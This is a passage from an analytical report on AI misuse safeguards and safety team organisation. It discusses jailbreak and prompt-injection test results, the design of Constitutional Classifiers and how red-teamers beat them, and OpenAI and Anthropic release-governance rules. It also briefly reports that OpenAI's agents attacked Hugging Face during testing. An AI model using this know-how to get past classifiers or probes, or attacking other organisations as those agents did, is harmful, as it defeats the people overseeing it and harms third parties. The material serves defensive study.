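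This is mildly reassuring, but some tests use a fixed set of attacks, while real attackers learn from their failures. Their five-hundredth attempt may be much better than their first. Once they find an attack that works, they can reuse or publish it, and almost every attempt then succeeds until the developer fixes the vulnerability. The simple sum therefore underestimates the risk from attackers who learn, although it overestimates the risk from those who just repeat themselves. This is why robustness staff also measure how many hours it takes to find a working attack.

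### What false alarms mean for staffing

A filter also flags people who aren't attacking anything. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | About 10,000 |

Only 95 of roughly 10,095 alarms (0.94%) are correct. The filter is accurate by most standards, but harmful requests are so rare that even its low error rate on harmless ones produces about a hundred false alarms for every correct one.

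If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, finding those 95 requests takes about 840 hours. If the 10 million requests are one day's traffic, the developer needs more than a hundred reviewers a day for a single type of harm. The reviewers would also spend almost all their time reading innocent conversations, which is bad for privacy and probably for their concentration.

Catching more harmful requests barely raises the share of alarms that are right. Even if the filter caught all 100 harmful requests, only 1% of its alarms would be right. If it instead cut its wrong flags from 0.1% to 0.01%, almost 9% would be right. Adding a second filter can help more. If it checks only the alarms from the first, and keeps 95% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones, about 190 alarms remain and almost half are right. However, the two filters together miss ten harmful requests instead of five. The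 second filter also has to make different mistakes from the first, or it will repeat the first one's wrong flags.

A developer therefore gets more from a few engineers who improve the filters than from another hundred people reading alarms. Software has to make most blocking decisions without waiting for a person, and reviewers should look at whole accounts. At these rates, an ordinary user who sends 1,000 requests will set off about one false alarm, so an account with forty alarms stands out. But that account may belong to a microbiologist whose normal work sets off the filter every day, and the reviewer has to know enough biology to judge whether the requests are legitimate.

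### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built around its models. One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects, separate from the document about Claude's character. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals.

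The researchers turn this list into a filter in several steps:

1. A helpful-only model writes questions that cover each subject on the list, along with harmless and harmful answers.
2. Software translates and paraphrases this material and combines it with known jailbreaks, and an automated red-teamer adds new attacks.
3. The researchers train both classifiers on the results, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless text.
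4. In use, the output classifier updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the answer off as soon as the score is too high.

When a new danger appears, staff can edit the list of permitted and forbidden subjects, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. The permitted subjects are as important as the forbidden ones, because examples of them train the classifiers not to block a student's homework.

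Sharma and colleagues wanted above all to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. They reasoned that the novice in the biology threat model needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten is of little use to him. A universal jailbreak in effect gives him a model without safeguards.

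To test the classifiers, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they report. It invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, and none got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success was caused by a programming error that kept sending text to the user after the classifier had been triggered.

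That is roughly the effort ten professionals would put in over three months. In RAND's classification of attempts to steal model weights, this is about the scale of an attack by a criminal syndicate, though a syndicate would work together and the bounty hunters presumably competed.

A more important limitation is that the bounty hunters attacked a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests to be a usable product. The researchers then built a more practical version, which refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The strongest evidence of robustness therefore comes from the prototype, not from the version with an acceptable refusal rate and running cost.

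### The second generation

Adaptive attackers have beaten many published defences, and within a year they had beaten this design too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks for a system with separate input and output classifiers, after 27 hours of work on average. The researchers then changed the design three times.

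First they replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This made the system more robust but required 50% more compute. Next they added a classifier that uses less compute to screen all traffic and pass only the suspicious part, about 10%, to the exchange classifier. The first classifier can flag traffic more readily because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

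In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the numbers the model computes while it writes. Because the model computes those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on one openly available model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They trained the probe to average its score over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word doesn't stop a harmless answer. They also designed the training so that the probe could treat the innocent opening of a harmful conversation as innocent.

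The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. This works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

In the table, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
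|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The large fall in compute is credible, but the gain in robustness is less certain because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were no better than the first and attempts were independent, red-teamers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement over the two-stage system without the probe could easily be luck, since a system no better than that one would produce the same result almost half the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and prizes changed between rounds. Anthropic seems to have cut the defence's compute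 use about thirtyfold without weakening it, and probably made it stronger.

No one found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. But bounty hunters had also failed to find one for the two-stage system, and expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty shows only what its participants could do for the prize offered. Anthropic also had the British and American government institutes for AI testing and the research organisation FAR.AI attack various versions of the system. These testers can spend longer on a problem and don't depend on a prize.

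The system refuses 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, which most customers will never notice. But the researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists may be refused far more often than other customers.

### Safeguards against misuse of Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

OpenAI also uses classifiers, but for Astra it put more of its new effort into the model itself. Two days before the release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI backs up these refusals with classifiers that can block a conversation, slower detection afterwards, and a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

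About one jailbreak in twelve still succeeded in that test. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without its other safeguards, so the rate is less alarming than it sounds for a model rated Critical. If the classifiers missed one jailbreak in twenty, and their misses were independent of the model's failures, fewer than one in 200 would get past both. Independence is as doubtful here as it was for repeated attempts, since an unusual request may cause both the model and the classifiers to fail.

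The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also needs care. In a similar set of tests in the system card, OpenAI used attacks that its programs had designed to beat earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do badly. Astra's results against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training are better evidence. Some of these attackers could hold a long conversation with the model and change their approach after each answer. OpenAI scored Astra by the worst case, so with ten attempts allowed, for example, the model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of them. Astra did better than its predecessors on this measure.

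To keep Fable 5.1 from being used for hacking, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe and checks whatever the probe flags with a second classifier. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers the requests that this system blocks. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers intervened so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

A false alarm is less annoying because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic took advantage of this to block more, choosing a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, and it admits that the classifiers will stop some harmless work. It hasn't found a jailbreak of critical severity, and it describes breaking the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

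Both companies also want to grade jailbreaks by how much harm they allow. Anthropic has published a severity scale that accounts for how much capability an attacker gains, and OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system. Without a common system, a developer that reports "no critical jailbreaks" may just have a stricter definition of "critical" than its competitor.

### Prompt injection in recent system cards

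Browser agents are the hardest products to protect because they read pages written by strangers and can fill in forms, click buttons and download files. When Anthropic launched a new version of its Claude browser extension, it ran tests with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 on its own, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones.

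Later models have better figures with safeguards on, though not always without them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards reduced the hijacking rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. The 31.5% is much higher than the 8.0% for Opus 4.5, but this doesn't show that the newer model is weaker, because Anthropic may have used different environments and stronger attackers. A robustness score always depends on the attacker, and developers improve their attackers along with their models.

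Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is excellent, but 129 scenarios are too few to show that the problem is solved. If attackers could break 2% of such scenarios, a sample of this size would still include none of them about one time in fourteen. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

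Comparing developers is harder still. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two companies got different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, probably because they used different attacks or settings, so the 8.5% and 2.0% are not directly comparable. Relative to GPT-5.6 Sol in each company's results, attacks succeeded a tenth as often against Opus 5 and about a third as often against Astra, so Opus 5 was probably more robust.

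Astra scored higher on OpenAI's own test, where it resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. That figure is an average over single attacks, whereas Gray Swan's counts a scenario as a failure if any of 15 attempts succeeds. Gray Swan's measure is more relevant to a customer whose agent reads hundreds of web pages a day.

### Does robustness need its own team?

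The min-max formula shows how much of this work belongs to other teams. The people who train the model choose $\theta$. Security staff routinely work out what an attacker can do, which is $\mathcal{S}$. The loss $L$ depends on which answers would cause serious harm, and to determine that, robustness staff need the preparedness team's threat models and the safety team's rules. Sharma and colleagues could define a universal jailbreak only because somebody had worked out what a novice needs. The "max", the search for the worst attack, is the part that robustness staff can most plausibly call their own.

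There are good reasons to give this search to a separate team. People who have built a filter tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it, and they want it to pass. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system had neither limitation. The skill is also rare and carries over from one danger to another. The same method produced classifiers for chemical weapons and for hacking, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that it could help against misaligned models. New jailbreaks also keep appearing long after release, when the preparedness team has moved on to the next model.

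The main argument against a separate robustness team is that it can find vulnerabilities but usually depends on others to fix them. OpenAI made Astra more robust largely by changing how it trained the model, and the error in Anthropic's bug bounty was in the software around the classifier. A team that owns none of these systems may end up writing reports for people with other priorities. It could also make a filter look better by blocking more requests, leaving the safety staff to handle complaints from microbiologists whose legitimate requests were blocked.

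It is also unclear whether jailbreaks and prompt injections belong together. The mathematics is similar, but the attackers, victims and remedies differ. Anthropic's system card covers robustness to jailbreaks for hacking in its chapter on cybersecurity and prompt injection in its chapter on agents. The line between adversarial robustness and security is no clearer. When it first seemed that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI grouped the two together, announcing more "robustness testing of our safeguards and security controls".

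On balance, developers should assign attack and defense to separate teams. An independent group can search for the worst attack and measure how well the safeguards hold, while the teams that run the model, the classifiers and the accounts each fix their own layer. The group needs a firm deadline for fixes or the power to delay a release, because otherwise the other teams can release the model without fixing the problems it reports.

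## Which teams do the work at each developer

A testing team's ability to delay a release depends heavily on its place in the company and who its head reports to. Developers rarely publish organisation charts, so outsiders have to infer this from job advertisements, statements to reporters and leaked memos.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has four departments that match the four workstreams. The table gives the closest fit as of late 2026. A year in brackets marks older information that may have changed. A dash means the table has no confirmed name, though each company presumably has people doing the work.

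| Developer | Preparedness | Security | Adversarial robustness | Safety (narrow sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, all under Saachi Jain | Security team; Matt Knight (2024) | Safety and alignment research teams (2025) | Safety Systems, under Jain; alignment research, under Mia Glaese; platform safety teams (2025) |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team; Logan Graham (2025) | Security group | Safeguards | Alignment Science; Jan Leike (2025). Safeguards, for usage policy and enforcement |
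| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety (2024) | — | Security and privacy researchers, for prompt injection (2025) | AGI Safety and Alignment; Rohin Shah (2024). Gemini Safety (2024) |
| Microsoft | — | — | AI Red Team; Ram Shankar Siva Kumar (2025) | Office of Responsible AI; Natasha Crampton (2025) |
| Meta | — | — | — | — |
| xAI | — | — | — | — |

OpenAI's clearest official account of its division of labour is *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025. The preparedness team identified and forecast dangerous capabilities. Safety and alignment research teams worked on making models safe, robust and reliable, so robustness was one of their duties rather than the job of a separate team. Platform safety teams wrote the usage policies, watched for breaches, acted on them and passed what they learned back to the researchers. OpenAI described its security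 practices, such as hiring people to attack its systems and guarding against insider threats, but didn't say which team was responsible for them.

The labels are still used loosely. On OpenAI's news page *Safety*, an October 2026 post about detecting misaligned models is labelled "Security", and a November post about Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, is labelled "Safety". Under the definitions used here, the first would be safety and the second security.

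Preparedness staff at OpenAI also do more than measure risk. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, makes the team responsible for keeping misuse safeguards, alignment tools and security measures on schedule, and for setting targets for other staff through the Preparedness Framework. The team therefore depends on people elsewhere in the company to build most of what it asks for. The threat modeller would cover every kind of danger, from biological weapons to loss of control, and would work with separate leads for biology and hacking to estimate the residual risk. The job also includes explaining to the rest of the company why an expensive safeguard is worth having. Another OpenAI advertisement, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, puts research on the dangers of self-improving AI under the same team.

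### The heads of Preparedness

| From | Who ran OpenAI's preparedness work |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Aleksander Madry |
| July 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
| About March 2025 | No dedicated head |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro |
| By August 2026 | Three subject leads under Saachi Jain |

OpenAI moved Madry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024 without announcing it. Candela took over the preparedness team, and Tejal Patwardhan managed it from day to day. In April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Candela had stepped down. He had written on LinkedIn that he was now an intern on a healthcare project because he wanted to build things again. OpenAI did not replace him, and a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that an advisory group chaired by Sandhini Agarwal had taken over governance.

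A former senior employee, speaking anonymously, told Obsolete that Madry's removal was especially worrying because he had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that a team's place on an org chart is a poor guide to its influence. Madry's successors had the same team but may have had much less say.

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a single head of Preparedness again. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that the head would develop threat models, run capability tests, set thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards. The post was inside the Safety Systems organisation. In 2023 OpenAI had announced Preparedness as a team alongside Safety Systems, so the new head would probably start a level lower in the company than Madry had.

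Altman explained the vacancy in a post quoted by Rogelberg (2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). He thought OpenAI already measured models' abilities well, but now needed to understand in more detail how people could abuse those abilities and how to limit the damage without losing the benefits. He also mentioned the safety of running systems that can improve themselves.

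On 4 February 2026 Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. According to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, Scandinaro had spent less than a year at Anthropic, after working at Google DeepMind on synthetic training data for Gemini. Altman said he and Scandinaro would make changes across the entire company, which suggests he expected the job to reach well beyond Safety Systems.

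### The other teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that the company planned to integrate the work more deeply into its research teams. Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. It had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. Part of its work went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Fortune (2024) reported that Brundage didn't specify where the other staff would go. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's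 leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

Reporters often list these closures together, which exaggerates how much technical safety work OpenAI lost. Platformer describes Mission Alignment as promoting the company's stated goal of making advanced AI benefit everyone, which is a different job from Superalignment's work on how to control a model smarter than its makers. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) nevertheless calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. The loss of Superalignment is more serious. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's computing power, but the team never received it, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete.

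### The merger with research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo seen by Maxwell Zeff, a reporter at Wired. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving after the reorganisation. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese.

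Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct say in decisions about models and launches.

Several people who knew the old arrangement left at about the same time. Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Agarwal, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. It also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's strongest models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. One of Axios's sources saw the wider executive departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

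Elsewhere at OpenAI, the head of a new Strategic Futures team, which shapes policy on catastrophic risk and self-improving AI, was due to start on 6 July. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, the incoming head wrote that the team would report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and would work on governance inside the company and on proposals for legislation. He expected to work closely with the Preparedness team. So at least one group with a broad view of severe risks now sits outside research, though it writes policy and doesn't test models.

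### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and for hacking. The company called the change streamlining ahead of its stock market listing, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

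OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told both Constantin's publication and ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". Constantin added this reply to her article and acknowledged that she should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

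In both accounts, OpenAI still does the work, and different senior people are responsible for biology and for hacking. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team.

OpenAI's job advertisement gives the company's account some support. It describes Preparedness as one team and also mentions leads for biology and hacking, so a single team can have a lead for each subject. But OpenAI could have written the advertisement before July. The Financial Times' account is also plausible, because OpenAI had spread the work over several teams once before, in 2025, and had said so openly.

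Oversight of the subject leads probably changed in July. In February they had a head of preparedness above them who worked only on severe risk. In August OpenAI described a reporting line from the subject leads to Jain, who has many other responsibilities, and didn't mention Scandinaro or his post. This was a short statement to reporters, which would leave out a lot, so the omission is weak evidence that the post no longer existed. OpenAI could settle the matter by naming whoever compares the risks across all three fields and saying whether that person has staff and a budget.

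The October news about OpenAI's safety staff concerned individuals and did not clarify which teams do the work. David Robinson, who had worked on the system cards, left after three and a half years. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls him the leader of the Safety Systems team, although Heidecke and then Jain headed that organisation. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

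### Anthropic

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team mostly does preparedness work, despite its name. It tests how a new model could help a hacker or someone making a biological weapon, and how much the model can do on its own. The Safeguards group does most of the red-teaming of the company's own safeguards. It also writes the usage policy, runs the classifiers and investigates accounts. Safeguards researchers developed the first Constitutional Classifiers.

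Anthropic therefore keeps robustness close to enforcement, whereas OpenAI described it in 2025 as part of research. Both choices have advantages. Staff who investigate accounts see what real attackers try and can tell colleagues who are training the next classifier. Researchers who train the model can fix a weakness in the model itself, which a filter would leave in place.

Anthropic's alignment staff study misalignment, including whether models deceive people or sabotage work. Soon after leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic to lead research similar to his work at Superalignment. Anthropic has a separate security group, so containing a model under test would involve alignment staff, security staff and the Frontier Red Team.

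In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The total doesn't show how many went to security. Reliability work keeps the service running and privacy work protects customers' data, so neither necessarily makes it harder for someone to steal a model or for a model to escape.

Even so, Anthropic's move differed from the merger at OpenAI. Chen's memo changed whom the safety staff report to, while Anthropic moved people from product work to protective work. Product engineers can do much of this work well. A specialist may find that a service has too many permissions or that an old password still works, but the engineers who built the service usually have to fix it. They are less prepared for an attack by a foreign intelligence agency and would need experienced security staff to direct them.

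### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has grouped preparedness with alignment. In 2024 its AGI Safety and Alignment team included Frontier Safety, which tested for dangerous capabilities, and researchers studying how to supervise and understand advanced models. A separate group, Gemini Safety, trained the models customers used. By 2025 the company's security and privacy researchers were working on defences against prompt injection, which would more naturally belong to Safeguards at Anthropic.

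Microsoft's AI Red Team, formed in 2018, attacks the company's AI products to find both security flaws and harmful behaviour, so its work covers both security and safety. The Office of Responsible AI sets the internal rules. Microsoft sells products built on other companies' models as well as its own, so its testers can find flaws that only another developer can train away.

The table has only dashes for Meta and xAI. Axios reported in 2024 that Meta and Google had both scattered their safety and responsibility staff in reorganisations, and that the companies defended this as better than isolating the work. A company that spreads the work widely enough may have no team for outsiders to name, which makes cuts to the work harder to notice.

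### The case for one dedicated team

A single team can compare dangers that specialists assess separately. OpenAI's three fields affect one another. Skill at hacking can defeat the monitoring for the other two, and faster AI research could make the dangers in biology and hacking arrive sooner. A biologist working only on biology is unlikely to spot either problem. Constantin objects to the July change for this reason, writing that no single team now "holds the whole picture".

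OpenAI could reply that Jain sees all three fields and that its advisory group considers every category. But Jain also has to run the rest of Safety Systems, and a committee mostly sees what specialists show it.

There is a little evidence about what happens without a clear overview. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures had been so siloed that the employee could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. The employee didn't say when this was, but if Madry or Candela was running the team at the time, having a dedicated team hadn't solved the problem.

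The other main argument is about independence. Critics cited by The Next Web say a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. A research executive has to produce better models on schedule, so safety staff who work for that executive may hesitate to recommend a delay, or may be overruled before anyone outside research hears their concerns.

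OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, including Korbak, who had been its main technical contact for METR when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

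Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was justified in firing three safety researchers because it has kept the evidence private. But Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, a note from its "research leaders". If the people who run research also answer for the dismissal of safety staff, employees may worry about raising concerns even when a particular dismissal was justified. The three researchers said they feared their firing had already had this effect.

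OpenAI's Superalignment team is weaker evidence for having a dedicated team than it first appears. It was a separate team co-led by one of the company's co-founders, but it reportedly didn't get the computing power it was promised. Having a separate team did make the failure visible, because if OpenAI had promised to spend 20% of its computing power on safety "throughout the company", it could have counted almost anything towards the total.

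### The case for spreading the work

Biology and hacking require different experts. A virologist and a browser security specialist may have little to discuss, and each can be more useful working with people who understand their field. A biologist who works with the people training a model can also suggest leaving dangerous material out of the training data before the model is finished.

Chen's argument about timing is the strongest one for spreading the work. If safety staff first see a model shortly before launch, they can recommend a delay or another filter, but they can't easily change how the model learned to behave. Harm can also occur before launch, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. That attack came in the same month as the merger, so it is little evidence of how well either arrangement works. It does show that safety staff need influence over research, which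 they could have without reporting to a research executive.

A dedicated team is also fragile, because it often depends on one person. OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness when their leaders left, and it had no dedicated head of preparedness for about ten months after Candela stepped down. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, OpenAI announced Scandinaro's appointment at about the time it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking. Staff must therefore have done most of the testing for that rating before he arrived. This is good evidence that a company can measure a single danger without a head of preparedness, but weaker evidence on whether anyone was looking at how the dangers combine.

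OpenAI's record since the merger also counts against the critics' prediction. The company has paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, even though its safety staff report to research. But it did so after its agents had attacked other organisations and while the press and politicians were watching. A harder test would be a risk that only a few employees know about, in a model due out the following week.

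Robinson's criticism applies to both arrangements. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* describes an essay in which he argued that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next without leaving enough time for care. He wants AI developers to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, moving safety staff into research will involve them in decisions earlier, but they may still not have enough time to do their work carefully.

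Outside assessors can supply some of the independence that an internal team lacks. According to thezvi, Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes plans for dispute-resolution procedures, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI can't fire these assessors for an unwelcome finding as it could an employee, though it could decline to invite them back. But Apollo has agreed in advance to examine four claims, all about whether models try to subvert their developers, so the programme is no substitute for having somebody look for new dangers all year.

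The best arrangement is probably a small central team with specialists spread through the company. The central team would maintain the threat models, compare risks across fields and write the findings. Biologists and security experts would work alongside the people who train the models. OpenAI's advertisement for a threat modeller calls that person a "central node", and the role would cover part of the central team's job. But one expert can only explain why a safeguard matters. The head of the central team should report to somebody who isn't responsible for releasing the next model on time.

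## Who decides: responsibility in published frameworks and in law

The head of a safety team can recommend a delay, but at OpenAI the chief executive decides whether to accept it. At Anthropic the chief executive shares such decisions with a Responsible Scaling Officer. Both companies publish rules on who assesses a model, who advises on it, who makes the final decision and who can reverse it. European and Californian laws now require some of these rules, but neither requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model.

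### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders. The group approves the threat models and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It also reads the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, judges the residual risk, and makes a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates.

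Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. It can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This prevents the group from delaying an urgent decision, such as shutting off a dangerous model. But the rule isn't limited to urgent or cautious decisions, so Altman could release a model without waiting for the group's advice.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. OpenAI wants fresh perspectives as well as experience, and short terms allow both. They also mean that a member who keeps recommending delays can be reappointed only by the person who receives those recommendations.

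The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework gives no one else power over the chief executive. However, Appendix B doesn't require him to tell the committee about a release in advance. If the board reversed a release afterward, OpenAI could withdraw the model from sale, but it couldn't undo what customers had already done with it.

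Employees provide a weaker check. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though access to very sensitive information is limited. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework.

In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage of a model's life "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under Appendix B, the group reviews every deployment the framework covers, so "may" seems like a weaker commitment. But the November statement also covers training, for which Appendix B provides less review, so it could instead mean that the group's role has expanded.

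### Anthropic's two signatures

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying it out. The officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources and interprets unclear passages.

Anthropic assesses most of its risk in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Its experts draft each report, and colleagues check it for weak reasoning and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. The policy doesn't cover disagreement between them, but a report presumably fails unless both approve it.

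They then send the report and their decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the Trust usually only receive this information, but both must explicitly approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose much of it.

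That is a good place to require more approval, because a company that wants to release a model will find the argument tempting. OpenAI's clause on relaxing safeguards when a competitor lacks them rests on the same argument but doesn't require the board's approval.

The weak point in Anthropic's rule is the word "major". The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and so may decide whether the rule applies, despite being one of the two people who would lose sole control of the decision if it did. But the board and the Trust see the report afterward and could object.

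The rules these people apply have become looser. Anthropic described its 2025 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't commit to following the recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

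Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic must match their level of protection or delay. Both conditions depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors' unreleased work, and it admits that it often won't know enough.

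*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. Outsiders could at least point to a broken promise under the old policy, but now they must dispute a judgement about risks and benefits.

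### The other developers

The last five rows of the table describe frameworks from 2025, which the companies may have revised since. A dash marks a role that the framework doesn't clearly assign.

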